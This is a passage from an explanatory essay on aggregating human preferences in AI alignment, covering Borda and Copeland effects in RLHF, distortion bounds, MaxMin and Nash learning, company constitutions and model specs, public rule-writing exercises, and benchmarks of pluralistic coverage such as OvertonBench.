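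Pooling has favored the majority in the cases so far, but it can hurt the majority when there are three or more answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

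Suppose raters compare three recommendations for the daughter: a care home (A), care at home with paid help (B), and care at home by relatives alone (C). The majority (55%) rank them A, B, C, and the rest (45%) rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

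B comes first even though most raters prefer A. Nobody ranks C first, but including it raises B's score because every rater prefers B to C. If the company had never shown anyone C, only the comparison between A and B would count, and A would win by 55% to 45%.

If raters compare each pair equally often and we set A's reward at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. An assistant that starts out equally likely to recommend each option and is then trained on these rewards with β = 1 recommends A 33% of the time, B 55% and C 12%. With β = 0.1, it recommends B 99.5% of the time and almost never recommends A, the majority's first choice.

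Borda count tends to rank an answer that most people find acceptable above one that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that it favours bland answers. This could be one reason assistants so often answer questions like the daughter's with a list of considerations, though I know of no direct test of this.

The result also depends on how many versions of each answer the raters see. Language models produce many near-copies of the same reply. If the company's sample contained nine rewordings of A and raters split evenly among them, A's score would be 51% and B's 50.5%, so A would win again even though no rater's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers in the sample. The developer has to decide how to measure similarity, and two replies that look alike to an engineer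 may differ in a way that matters to the daughter's aunts.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the rewards. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these pairwise votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the majority's preference prevails. However, a 55% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, compared training on majority labels with training on every vote, using multiple-choice questions about Indonesian values, each answered by five Indonesians. A small model scored 65.1% with majority labels and 68.9% with every vote. Keeping every vote also gave it more training records, which may explain some of the gain. The result is consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that majority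 voting discards useful disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also lets raters gain by lying. If the 55% who want A pretended to rank C above B, the scores would be 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and A would win. Paid raters who see one pair at a time would struggle to coordinate this, but an organised group of users pressing the feedback buttons in an app might manage it.

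Real reward models can also give an answer a lower score than another even when every rater prefers it, which Borda count never does. This can happen because a reward model scores all answers with one set of parameters, so improving the fit on many common comparisons can worsen it on a rare one. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that fitted rewards can reverse a unanimous preference in this way in a simple class of reward models.

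### What comparisons leave out

A rater who slightly prefers A and a rater who finds B unbearable may both click on A. Suppose raters compare just two replies. For 60% of them, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If everyone picks the reply they value more, A wins by 60% to 40%. The average values are

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

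When feedback is pooled like votes, the option most people prefer wins, even if the alternative would be only slightly worse for the majority and much better for the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback removes information that poorer students badly need. The researchers proved that no method can always rank options correctly by their average value to users from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

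Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified a condition under which pooling does recover the average valuation. Roughly, people's valuations must scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. This may hold for two phrasings of the same advice, but it fails when one answer divides people much more than another, as advice about a care home might. It is also not obvious that stronger feelings should always count for more. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

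Hesitation can reveal some of what a vote hides. If raters sometimes choose the reply they value slightly less, close calls will split more evenly than strong preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their theory. They give each rater a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−η(value of x − value of y))

A high η means that raters nearly always choose what they value more. In the example, with η = 10, the 60% group chooses A only 73% of the time, and the 40% group almost never does, so A's share of all choices falls to 44% and B wins. With η = 20, the first group chooses A 88% of the time, and A wins again with 53%. More decisive raters can therefore give the developer less information about what matters to them.

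Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, the highest average value that any policy could achieve divided by the average value that the trained assistant achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example with decisive raters, it is 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6. They ask how bad it can get when values range from 0 to 1. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

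(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

For pooled rewards without a penalty for leaving the starting model, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee possible | Upper limit for pooled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large η, the worst case for pooled rewards is at least about η, which is twice the best possible guarantee. With the penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially in η, and it has no limit for some ways of choosing which pairs raters see.

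The exponential case shows how pooling can harm a majority. Raters almost always compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the assistant hardly ever gives. Most raters like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority loves b. Because a and b both usually lose to c, the minority's few votes are enough to give b the higher reward of the two. The penalty keeps the assistant from moving to c, so it settles on b, even though most raters prefer both of the other answers.

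This construction depends on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model produces. In ordinary RLHF, the starting model often generates the answers raters compare, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion could be when the two match. A developer can't rule out losses as large as their bounds, but typical losses may be much smaller.

### Repairs and their costs

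Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine feedback. The table applies the main ones to the two examples above, assuming decisive raters and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Method | Care options, 55% against 45% | Two replies, 60% against 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rewards | B | A |
| Nash learning | A | A |
| Shares proportional to first choices | A 55%, B 45% | A 60%, B 40% |
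| MaxMin | Depends on how strongly each group feels | A 9%, B 91% |

MaxMin aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single reward model must fit some groups badly. Their lower limit on the error rises as a group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. They then trained a reward model on choices by two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller one, below the 50% expected from guessing.

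MaxMin sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and repeatedly updates the assistant towards whichever group is currently worst off. On one dataset, the assistant beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. The figures were 55% and 45% for an assistant trained with one reward model on data split ten to one between the groups. But MaxMin seems to have learned from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is probably with one reward model trained on equal groups, which gave 56% and 52%. GPT-4 judged responses to only 50 prompts, so gaps of this size could be partly luck.

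MaxMin also ignores the size of a group. Suppose 99% of people value A at 1 and B at 0.3, while 1% value A at 0 and B at 0.5. MaxMin would give A only one time in six, and the average value would fall from 0.99 to 0.42. The same would happen if the second group were one person in a million. A developer also needs to compare how much different groups value an answer, which their choices don't directly reveal. *MPO* (2025) lists practical problems as well, including unstable training and the expense of several reward models.

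Nash learning replaces the single scale of rewards with a search for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a vote among the raters (*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). This helps when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that it also achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion, with or without the penalty.

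That guarantee concerns the average person and offers a minority little protection. When one answer beats every other in a direct vote, Nash learning without a penalty always gives that answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that even when two answers are almost tied, both Nash learning and pooled rewards always favour the one with slightly more support. A tiny shift in opinion could completely reverse the assistant's behaviour.

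Kim and colleagues want how often a model gives each answer to reflect the share of raters who rank that answer first. Pairwise comparisons aren't enough to determine those shares exactly. Every pair splits evenly if half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, but also if all six possible rankings are equally common. Yet nobody ranks B first in the first population, while a third of raters do in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the data and guarantee each group at least some fraction of its share. Their method also limits how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences.

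Proportional shares reflect only each rater's first choice. In the two-reply example, they produce an average value of 0.74, compared with 0.94 for always giving B. They also mean that the daughter gets a reply chosen at random, and her chance of hearing about home care depends on the raters' views rather than her own.

Xiao and colleagues address preference collapse by replacing the usual penalty with one that rewards variety, so that a response preferred 90% of the time makes up 90% of the output. In their first attempt, OPT-1.3B wrote gibberish, because giving every possible text some probability gives nonsense a large total share. They then applied the new penalty only to text that was already reasonably likely under the starting model. This brought the assistants' preferences 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's on their measure. However, the starting model then determines what counts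 as sensible text, which could exclude a community's less common ways of speaking.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward models whose disagreements match the raters'. If 30% of raters prefer one response to another, about 30% of the reward models should too. The developer doesn't need to know which group each rater belongs to, but still has to decide which reward model should shape the answer to a particular person.

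If the developer does know the groups, one assistant can answer them differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst cases, but disagreements about coffee are less painful than disagreements about a parent's care. A developer also needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons to get the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population. The assistant must also know which groups a user belongs to, and the daughter may not have told it.

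### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to choose who gives feedback, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. The strongest support for this is that developers already use voting rules, often without having chosen them. In the care example, switching from individual votes to majority labels changes the recommendation from B to A, though a team may think of the switch as cleaning the data.

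Collecting more information from each rater would remove some of the difficulty. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two strong views. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. How long raters take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

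Even a developer with complete information about people's preferences would face a moral choice about how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so a developer who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either. A developer who multiplies the numbers together, a rule that favours equality, would choose the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

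## The view that one shared standard should serve everyone

All the voting rules above start from what raters happen to prefer. Some philosophers and AI researchers instead want an assistant to follow one public standard, the same for everyone, which its authors can defend with reasons and not just a count of votes. The standard need not lead everyone to the same decision. For example, it might tell an assistant to explain the options for a frail father and leave the choice to the family, and two daughters could hear the same explanation and reach opposite conclusions.

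### What a common default offers

The daughter's aunt may suspect that an assistant talked her niece into choosing a care home. If the assistant gives everyone the same default, the aunt, a journalist or a regulator can check by asking it the same question. If it adapts to each user, one person's conversation is poor evidence of what others will get, and a bad pattern could go unnoticed for a long time.

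A written standard also gives critics something definite to object to. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* points out that people can understand principles more easily than large datasets of individual choices, which makes principles easier to evaluate in public. For example, people can object to a sentence that tells an assistant to put a carer's wellbeing first, even though few of them could find the same fault in a million paired ratings.

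A shared standard can protect minorities who are too few to win a vote. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider raters who judge whether text is harmful. If most of the raters don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their pooled judgements will probably miss them too. A rule against such text applies however few of the raters are Jewish. In an essay on justice and AI, Gabriel argues that some AI systems must support citizens' rights and that developers must pay particular attention to the effects on the worst-off. This protection has limits. A right to respectful treatment would stop an assistant from mocking the daughter's sense of duty, but wouldn't make it treat that duty as its starting point.

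Finally, a common default doesn't require the assistant to guess who is asking. As the European survey showed, group labels reveal little about any one person, so an assistant that guessed from a surname would often be wrong. A daughter who has left her community's religion might find a wrong guess more offensive than a generic reply.

### Principles that people could accept

These advantages would belong to almost any fixed standard, including a bad one. Its defenders also need a way to choose what it contains.

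Developers often aim for an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, find this formula incomplete because it gives too little guidance to systems that work in many areas and affect several parties. It doesn't settle, for example, how to weigh help for a daughter against harm to her father. They also think it has the wrong kind of justification, because people with different beliefs about value need reasons for how a system treats them, and the formula provides none. They propose that developers align systems with principles that come out of a fair process. A community might then accept a principle it would not have chosen, much as voters accept losing a fair election.

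One candidate for such a process is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know what position they will occupy, so they can't favour themselves. Someone choosing a standard for advice about ageing parents would not know whether she was the daughter, the father or a brother abroad, or whether her family regarded care at home as a duty. When *Using the Veil of Ignorance* tested a version of this with real participants, those who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose a principle that helped the worst-off.

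Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start instead from the assistant's role. They observe that raters usually judge how well an answer meets criteria such as truthfulness, and seldom report what they would want for themselves. Training on ratings therefore already teaches a model the norms of a role, even if researchers call the data "preferences". They propose that the people concerned negotiate those norms openly. In their sketch, a good assistant does not assume that it knows a person's values, or that a preference in one context carries over to another. It recognises that some options are hard to compare, and helps the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It also respects the interests of people outside the conversation.

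An assistant that met this description would probably ask the daughter what she and her father believe they owe each other. It would not treat her own health as decisive. But the description is not neutral either, because it gives great weight to individual autonomy. In some communities, a good adviser would remind a daughter of her duty before she had made up her mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. They also want different norms for different roles rather than one standard for all of AI. If people cannot agree about a system that hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. A religious community could therefore have its own assistant for family advice, so the scheme is more permissive than the phrase "shared standard" suggests.

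### A bargain about the father

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, offer a more exact method. Contractualism is the family of theories that justifies moral rules by the agreements people would make under suitable conditions. Levine and colleagues score an arrangement by multiplying together how much each person gains from it, compared with what would happen if they reached no agreement:

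mutual benefit = (gain to person 1) × (gain to person 2) × … × (gain to person N)

Suppose that without an agreement the daughter will carry on alone until she collapses, and a hospital will then send her father to whichever home has a bed. She has one brother. With invented numbers for the gains, three plans might compare like this:

| Plan | Daughter | Father | Brother | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
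| Move to a care home now | 6 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 24 |
| Care at home, with the brother sharing the nights | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 36 |
| Care at home by the daughter, with some paid help | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 |

Sharing the nights has the lowest sum but the highest product, because multiplying favours equal gains. If the father liked the care home better than expected, so that his gain there were 2 instead of 1, its product would rise to 48 and the recommendation would change. One standard can therefore give different families different advice, and it counts the father's gains even though he isn't in the conversation.

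An assistant can't carry out a full negotiation for every question. Levine and colleagues want it to choose among less demanding methods by weighing the expected benefit of each against the computing, time and information it requires. For an ordinary question, it could follow a rule such as "ask what the parent wants before recommending a move". For an unusual case with high stakes, it could simulate what the people affected would say to one another.

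To illustrate the trade-off, they wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when nobody can reach him. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in the easy half, while breaking it would benefit everyone in the hard half. Models told to follow rules used little computing but often failed the hard cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but used the most computing. Models that chose between the two methods were usually accurate and used an amount in between. The researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, defining them as what a bargain would produce. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow the procedure, but it can't show that the procedure leads to good decisions.

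The family example also shows some weaknesses. The assistant has only the daughter's account to rely on when estimating what her father and brother would gain. The brother may also have an unfair advantage, because he loses least if they fail to agree and so can hold out for a plan that requires little of him. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation, which might reduce this advantage.

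Her aunts would have a deeper objection, that a duty to one's father is not open to negotiation. The table counts duty only as something that makes people better or worse off. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a contractualist could use another test, such as whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. But the aunts might reasonably reject a principle that leaves the duty optional, and a daughter with no help might reasonably reject one that makes it binding.

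### What the companies have written

Anthropic published its current style of constitution in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues write in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it runs to 84 pages and that its main intended reader is Claude itself. Azar describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

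In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give balanced information in neutral language on contested questions. Where ethical traditions conflict, they want it to favour cooperation, compromise and terms that a wide range of people could accept. They mention the veil of ignorance as a useful aid and warn against flattening the world's diversity. This approach is close to the contractualist view, although Anthropic chose the principles itself. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

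OpenAI's Model Spec gives much of its guidance as named rules with examples. It tells models to assume an objective point of view, to have no agenda of their own, and to present perspectives from any part of the spectrum of opinion. Users can change many of the defaults, so someone who wants advice from within their own tradition can ask for it.

Under either document, an assistant would probably list the duty to care for a father at home as one of several considerations. Many readers would find that balanced, but her community would object to it just as it did to the original reply.

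### A test with 300,000 dilemmas

These documents also leave a great deal to interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for the gaps using requests in which two reasonable values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that researchers had found in Claude's conversations, and had language models turn each pair into a user's request. They also produced versions in which the user already favoured one of the two values. One request asked for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its costs.

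More than 300,000 requests remained after near-duplicates were removed. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and on more than 70,000 the disagreement involved most of the models.

Models from different companies might disagree because their makers want different things, so the comparison of five OpenAI models that share one Model Spec is more informative. Three models from different companies judged the responses, and a response failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

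| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests on which the five strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

We would expect more individual failures when answers vary widely, since more kinds of answer give more chances to break a rule. This does not explain as easily why all five models failed together more often. If the models tried very different answers and none complied, the rules may have been impossible to satisfy together. In some cases, refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering broke a safety rule.

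The judges also interpreted the rules differently. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of 5,000 responses, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change because they conflicted with the family's beliefs, and the response provided one. OpenAI's o3 rated the response compliant because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet found that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. People would probably disagree about this for the same reasons.

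These figures don't measure how often ordinary users run into a gap, because the researchers designed every request to force a conflict. Even so, all five OpenAI models complied on about three-quarters of the random requests. Some failures may also come from the models rather than the document. *SpecEval* (2025) examines this separately by auditing whether models follow their developers' published specifications. The stress test used OpenAI's 2025 rules and came before Claude's 2026 constitution, which relies more on judgement. That constitution could well leave more questions open, though its explanations may help a model settle conflicts that a list of rules cannot.

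Human raters have the same difficulty. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares people who apply written principles to judges, who also have to interpret general rules and settle conflicts between them, but argues that raters have far more unexamined freedom. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial share of rating data the principles either conflict or give no reason to prefer one answer, which leaves someone to decide. Razeghi adds that an audit using a fixed set of texts can miss these decisions, because they appear only in the answers a model gives in use. A defender of shared standards could do what legal systems do and publish decisions on hard cases so that later decisions follow them. Adding principles would not be enough, since each new principle can conflict with the old ones.

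### Who writes the standard

If a standard leaves so much open, it matters a great deal who writes and interprets it. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that a company's constitution lacks political legitimacy on questions where people reasonably disagree. They also doubt that it gives users enough reason to believe a controversial answer. They make the same criticisms of crowdsourcing and training on raters' choices, so asking more people would not automatically solve the problem.

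Two companies have asked the public what rules an assistant should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how one of them, Anthropic, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to invite about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers wrote a constitution from the statements that had broad support across groups with different opinions. It shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own constitution but put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

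They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a test covering nine categories, such as age and religion, and did equally well in language and mathematics. It tended to reframe contentious subjects positively where the other model refused. This shows that a company can train a working assistant on rules the public wrote. But a method that keeps only widely supported statements leaves out whatever divides people. It works better for a rule against discrimination than for a question about what children owe their parents. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, also point out that only Americans took part.

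*Collective alignment* describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible responses to contested requests and explain their rankings. OpenAI compared these with the rankings its Model Spec implied and found that they mostly agreed. It studied the disagreements, drafted changes and adopted some of them. It did not adopt others, including one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale manipulation.

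A single survey falls short of what LaCroix asks for, because it gives people no way to object to what a company does with their answers. He sees alignment as a continuing problem of governance, in which the communities a system affects need ways to contest and reshape decisions.

Some governments also set standards for the values that models express. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's specifications. China's rules go further. Its interim measures on generative AI services for the public, which took effect in August 2023, require models to embody socialist values and forbid content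 that undermines state power or national unity. An assistant that followed the Chinese rules on political questions would be unlikely to count as neutral under the US order.

A shared standard is exposed to government pressure because a government can target one document, and a change to it reaches every user at once. Defenders' best answer is that governments can also pressure companies whose standards are secret, and that the public is more likely to notice a change in a published text.

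### What people say they want

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale doubt that people agree enough for one standard. They analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers across 75 countries, which asked people to write a few sentences of instructions for an AI system to follow whatever the task. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Friendliness and care came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Only one person made a request that the researchers classified as honouring elders.

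People who asked for truth also meant different things by it. Some wanted facts from recognised experts, some wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims they thought others were censoring. On other subjects, people wanted opposite things. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them.

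A defender can reply that these percentages measure what came to mind, not what people would accept. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge, someone who writes three sentences and leaves out politeness has not asked for rudeness. The same survey also asked people to rate the importance of particular qualities from 0 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, report averages of 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 81 for safety. Reflecting the person's own values came last of the seven qualities they analysed, at 54. Far more people seem to agree about the basics than the open answers suggest.

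Some of the open answers also support a common default. About 18% of respondents objected to an AI system that is biased or tries to influence its users, and many wanted it to leave decisions to them. Several wrote instructions with exceptions, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked". A shared standard can include exceptions like these, which would resolve much of the conflict over human-like behaviour. It can't let users lift every safety restriction, because some protect other people.

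Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found a reason not to rely on users' choices. They checked a random sample of 50 conversations from the survey and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the response with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how people can sincerely want accuracy and still choose inaccurate responses. More ratings would only repeat this problem, but it could be corrected by a rule that requires accuracy, with people to check the facts.

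Ratings of how much it mattered to reflect a person's own values averaged 54 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26. It mattered a great deal to some people, and the default may serve them worst. Chen and colleagues found that knowing about an individual hardly helped to predict which response that person would choose. The largest gain in accuracy was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's pooled choices. But half of the participants had held six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate reliably what each of them cared about.

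## The view that assistants should reflect the range of human views

Pluralists argue that even a carefully written standard takes sides when reasonable people disagree, because no single answer is neutral. For example, an assistant that tells every daughter to start by asking what her father wants puts his choice ahead of her duty, and one that tells her to start with her duty does the reverse. Pluralists want an assistant to show or reproduce the disagreement instead of settling it.

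Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give several reasons for assistants to reflect a range of views. Disagreement among raters, which pooling treats as noise, carries information about what people value. Many societies value room for competing views for its own sake, and people deliberate better when they meet ideas other than their own. Sorensen and colleagues also worry about many decisions depending on the same algorithm. A village doctor who favours care homes influences a few dozen families, and the doctor in the next village may favour something else, but an assistant with one answer gives the same advice to everyone who asks.

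### Three aims

Sorensen and colleagues define three different meanings of "reflecting" a range of views. Suppose that in the daughter's country, 50% of people think a family in her position should share the care at home with paid help, 30% favour a care home, and 20% think the children should do all the caring themselves.

An assistant with *Overton pluralism* gives every reasonable answer in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. The daughter would read why some families share the care, why others choose a care home, and why others think only the children should provide it.

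Under *distributional pluralism*, an assistant gives each answer as often as the population does. If 1,000 daughters asked, each would hear the case for only one option: about 500 for sharing the care, 300 for a care home and 200 for care by the children alone.

*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from whatever perspective the user names. If the daughter asked what advice her community would give, the assistant would start from the duty and then discuss which relatives could take the nights. Following her own values is a further task, since they may differ from her community's.

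An assistant that lists all three options every time achieves one aim but fails at another, because its replies cover the range of views but never vary. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-training causes a similar change. A pretrained model gives varied answers to an open question, while the assistant made from it gives longer answers that each combine several of the earlier ones and leave out irrelevant material. Some of the variety that seems to disappear in post-training may therefore remain within each reply. This can't explain why some models choose the same answer almost every time on multiple-choice surveys, where each answer can include only one option.

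### Testing whether a reply covers the range

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, recommend two measures for Overton pluralism:

coverage = views in the reply that people hold / all views that people hold

validity = views in the reply that people hold / all views in the reply

If people hold four views about the father and a reply presents five, including three of those four, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. A model could raise its coverage by listing as many views as it can, but its validity would fall. Evaluators also have to count paraphrases as one view, or a model could score well by repeating the same view in different words.

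Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, including "Should children look after parents in their old age?" Each of 1,208 Americans wrote short answers to three questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' replies represented their own view. Participants also voted on others' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted each group as one viewpoint. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4.

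On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, held by about 61% and 5% of participants. It scored 0.33 with every viewpoint counted equally, and 0.66 with viewpoints weighted by how many people held them. None of the other seven models covered any of the six.

| Coverage over all 60 questions | Viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints weighted by size |
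|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Hypothetical reply covering one viewpoint (the largest, when weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Best reply to each viewpoint from any of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |

By the weighted measure, seven of the eight models did worse than a reply that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view don't always agree on whether a reply represents it, which makes it harder for a large group's average to reach 4.

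A perfect score would not be a sensible target, though. Each question had only about 60 participants, and the political questions produced an average of 9.6 viewpoints each. On universal basic income, one viewpoint belonged to a single participant (1.7%). The unweighted score penalises a model as much for missing that person as for missing a majority. For a perfect score, a reply to the question about firing government workers would have needed to satisfy 19 groups.

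The eight models are also old now. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how people would rate some newer models on the political questions. Predicted coverage was 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, within or below the range of the older models. For the original models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions gave much the same ranking as people's ratings, but its predicted coverage for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.10 too high.

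Covering more views may make a reply look less neutral. Among seven models that people in another study had rated for political slant, those that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). With so few models, this could easily be chance, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a generic centrist reply can avoid seeming biased by leaving out minority views.

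A reply can also include a view without representing the person who holds it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to present several perspectives, changed the instructions for the automated judge on this test. The judge had estimated how well a reply would represent a particular user. Under the new instructions, it looked for that user's perspective among the others in the reply. The daughter's aunt might agree that the assistant had included the duty, in the third of five paragraphs, and still feel that the reply did not represent her.

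### Adding the missing views

Asking a model to be even-handed is the cheapest remedy, but *Modular Pluralism* (2024) found that it gave unreliable gains and often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. The paper's alternative is to supply the views from outside. The researchers trained six copies of a small language model, each on news or social media from the left, centre or right. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment, and a larger model uses the comments according to the aim:

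- For an Overton reply, it summarises all of them.
- For a steered reply, it picks the comment that best fits the stated perspective and answers from that.
- For a distribution, it reads each comment separately, estimates the probability of each option, and averages the estimates using the communities' shares of the population as weights.

Suppose one community makes up 30% of the population and a second makes up 70%. If the larger model gives care at home a probability of 90% given the first community's comment and 20% given the second's, the weighted average is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, or 41%.

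Coverage of relevant values rose by 68.5% on average, but from a low base. With the six community models, ChatGPT's replies reflected 29% of the values on the researchers' list, and this rose to 38% when the researchers added models trained on descriptions of each continent's culture. The method's main advantage is that developers can add a community later without retraining the larger model. Adding a model for Africa reduced the distance between the system's answers and surveys from Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, although a whole continent is very broad to treat as one community.

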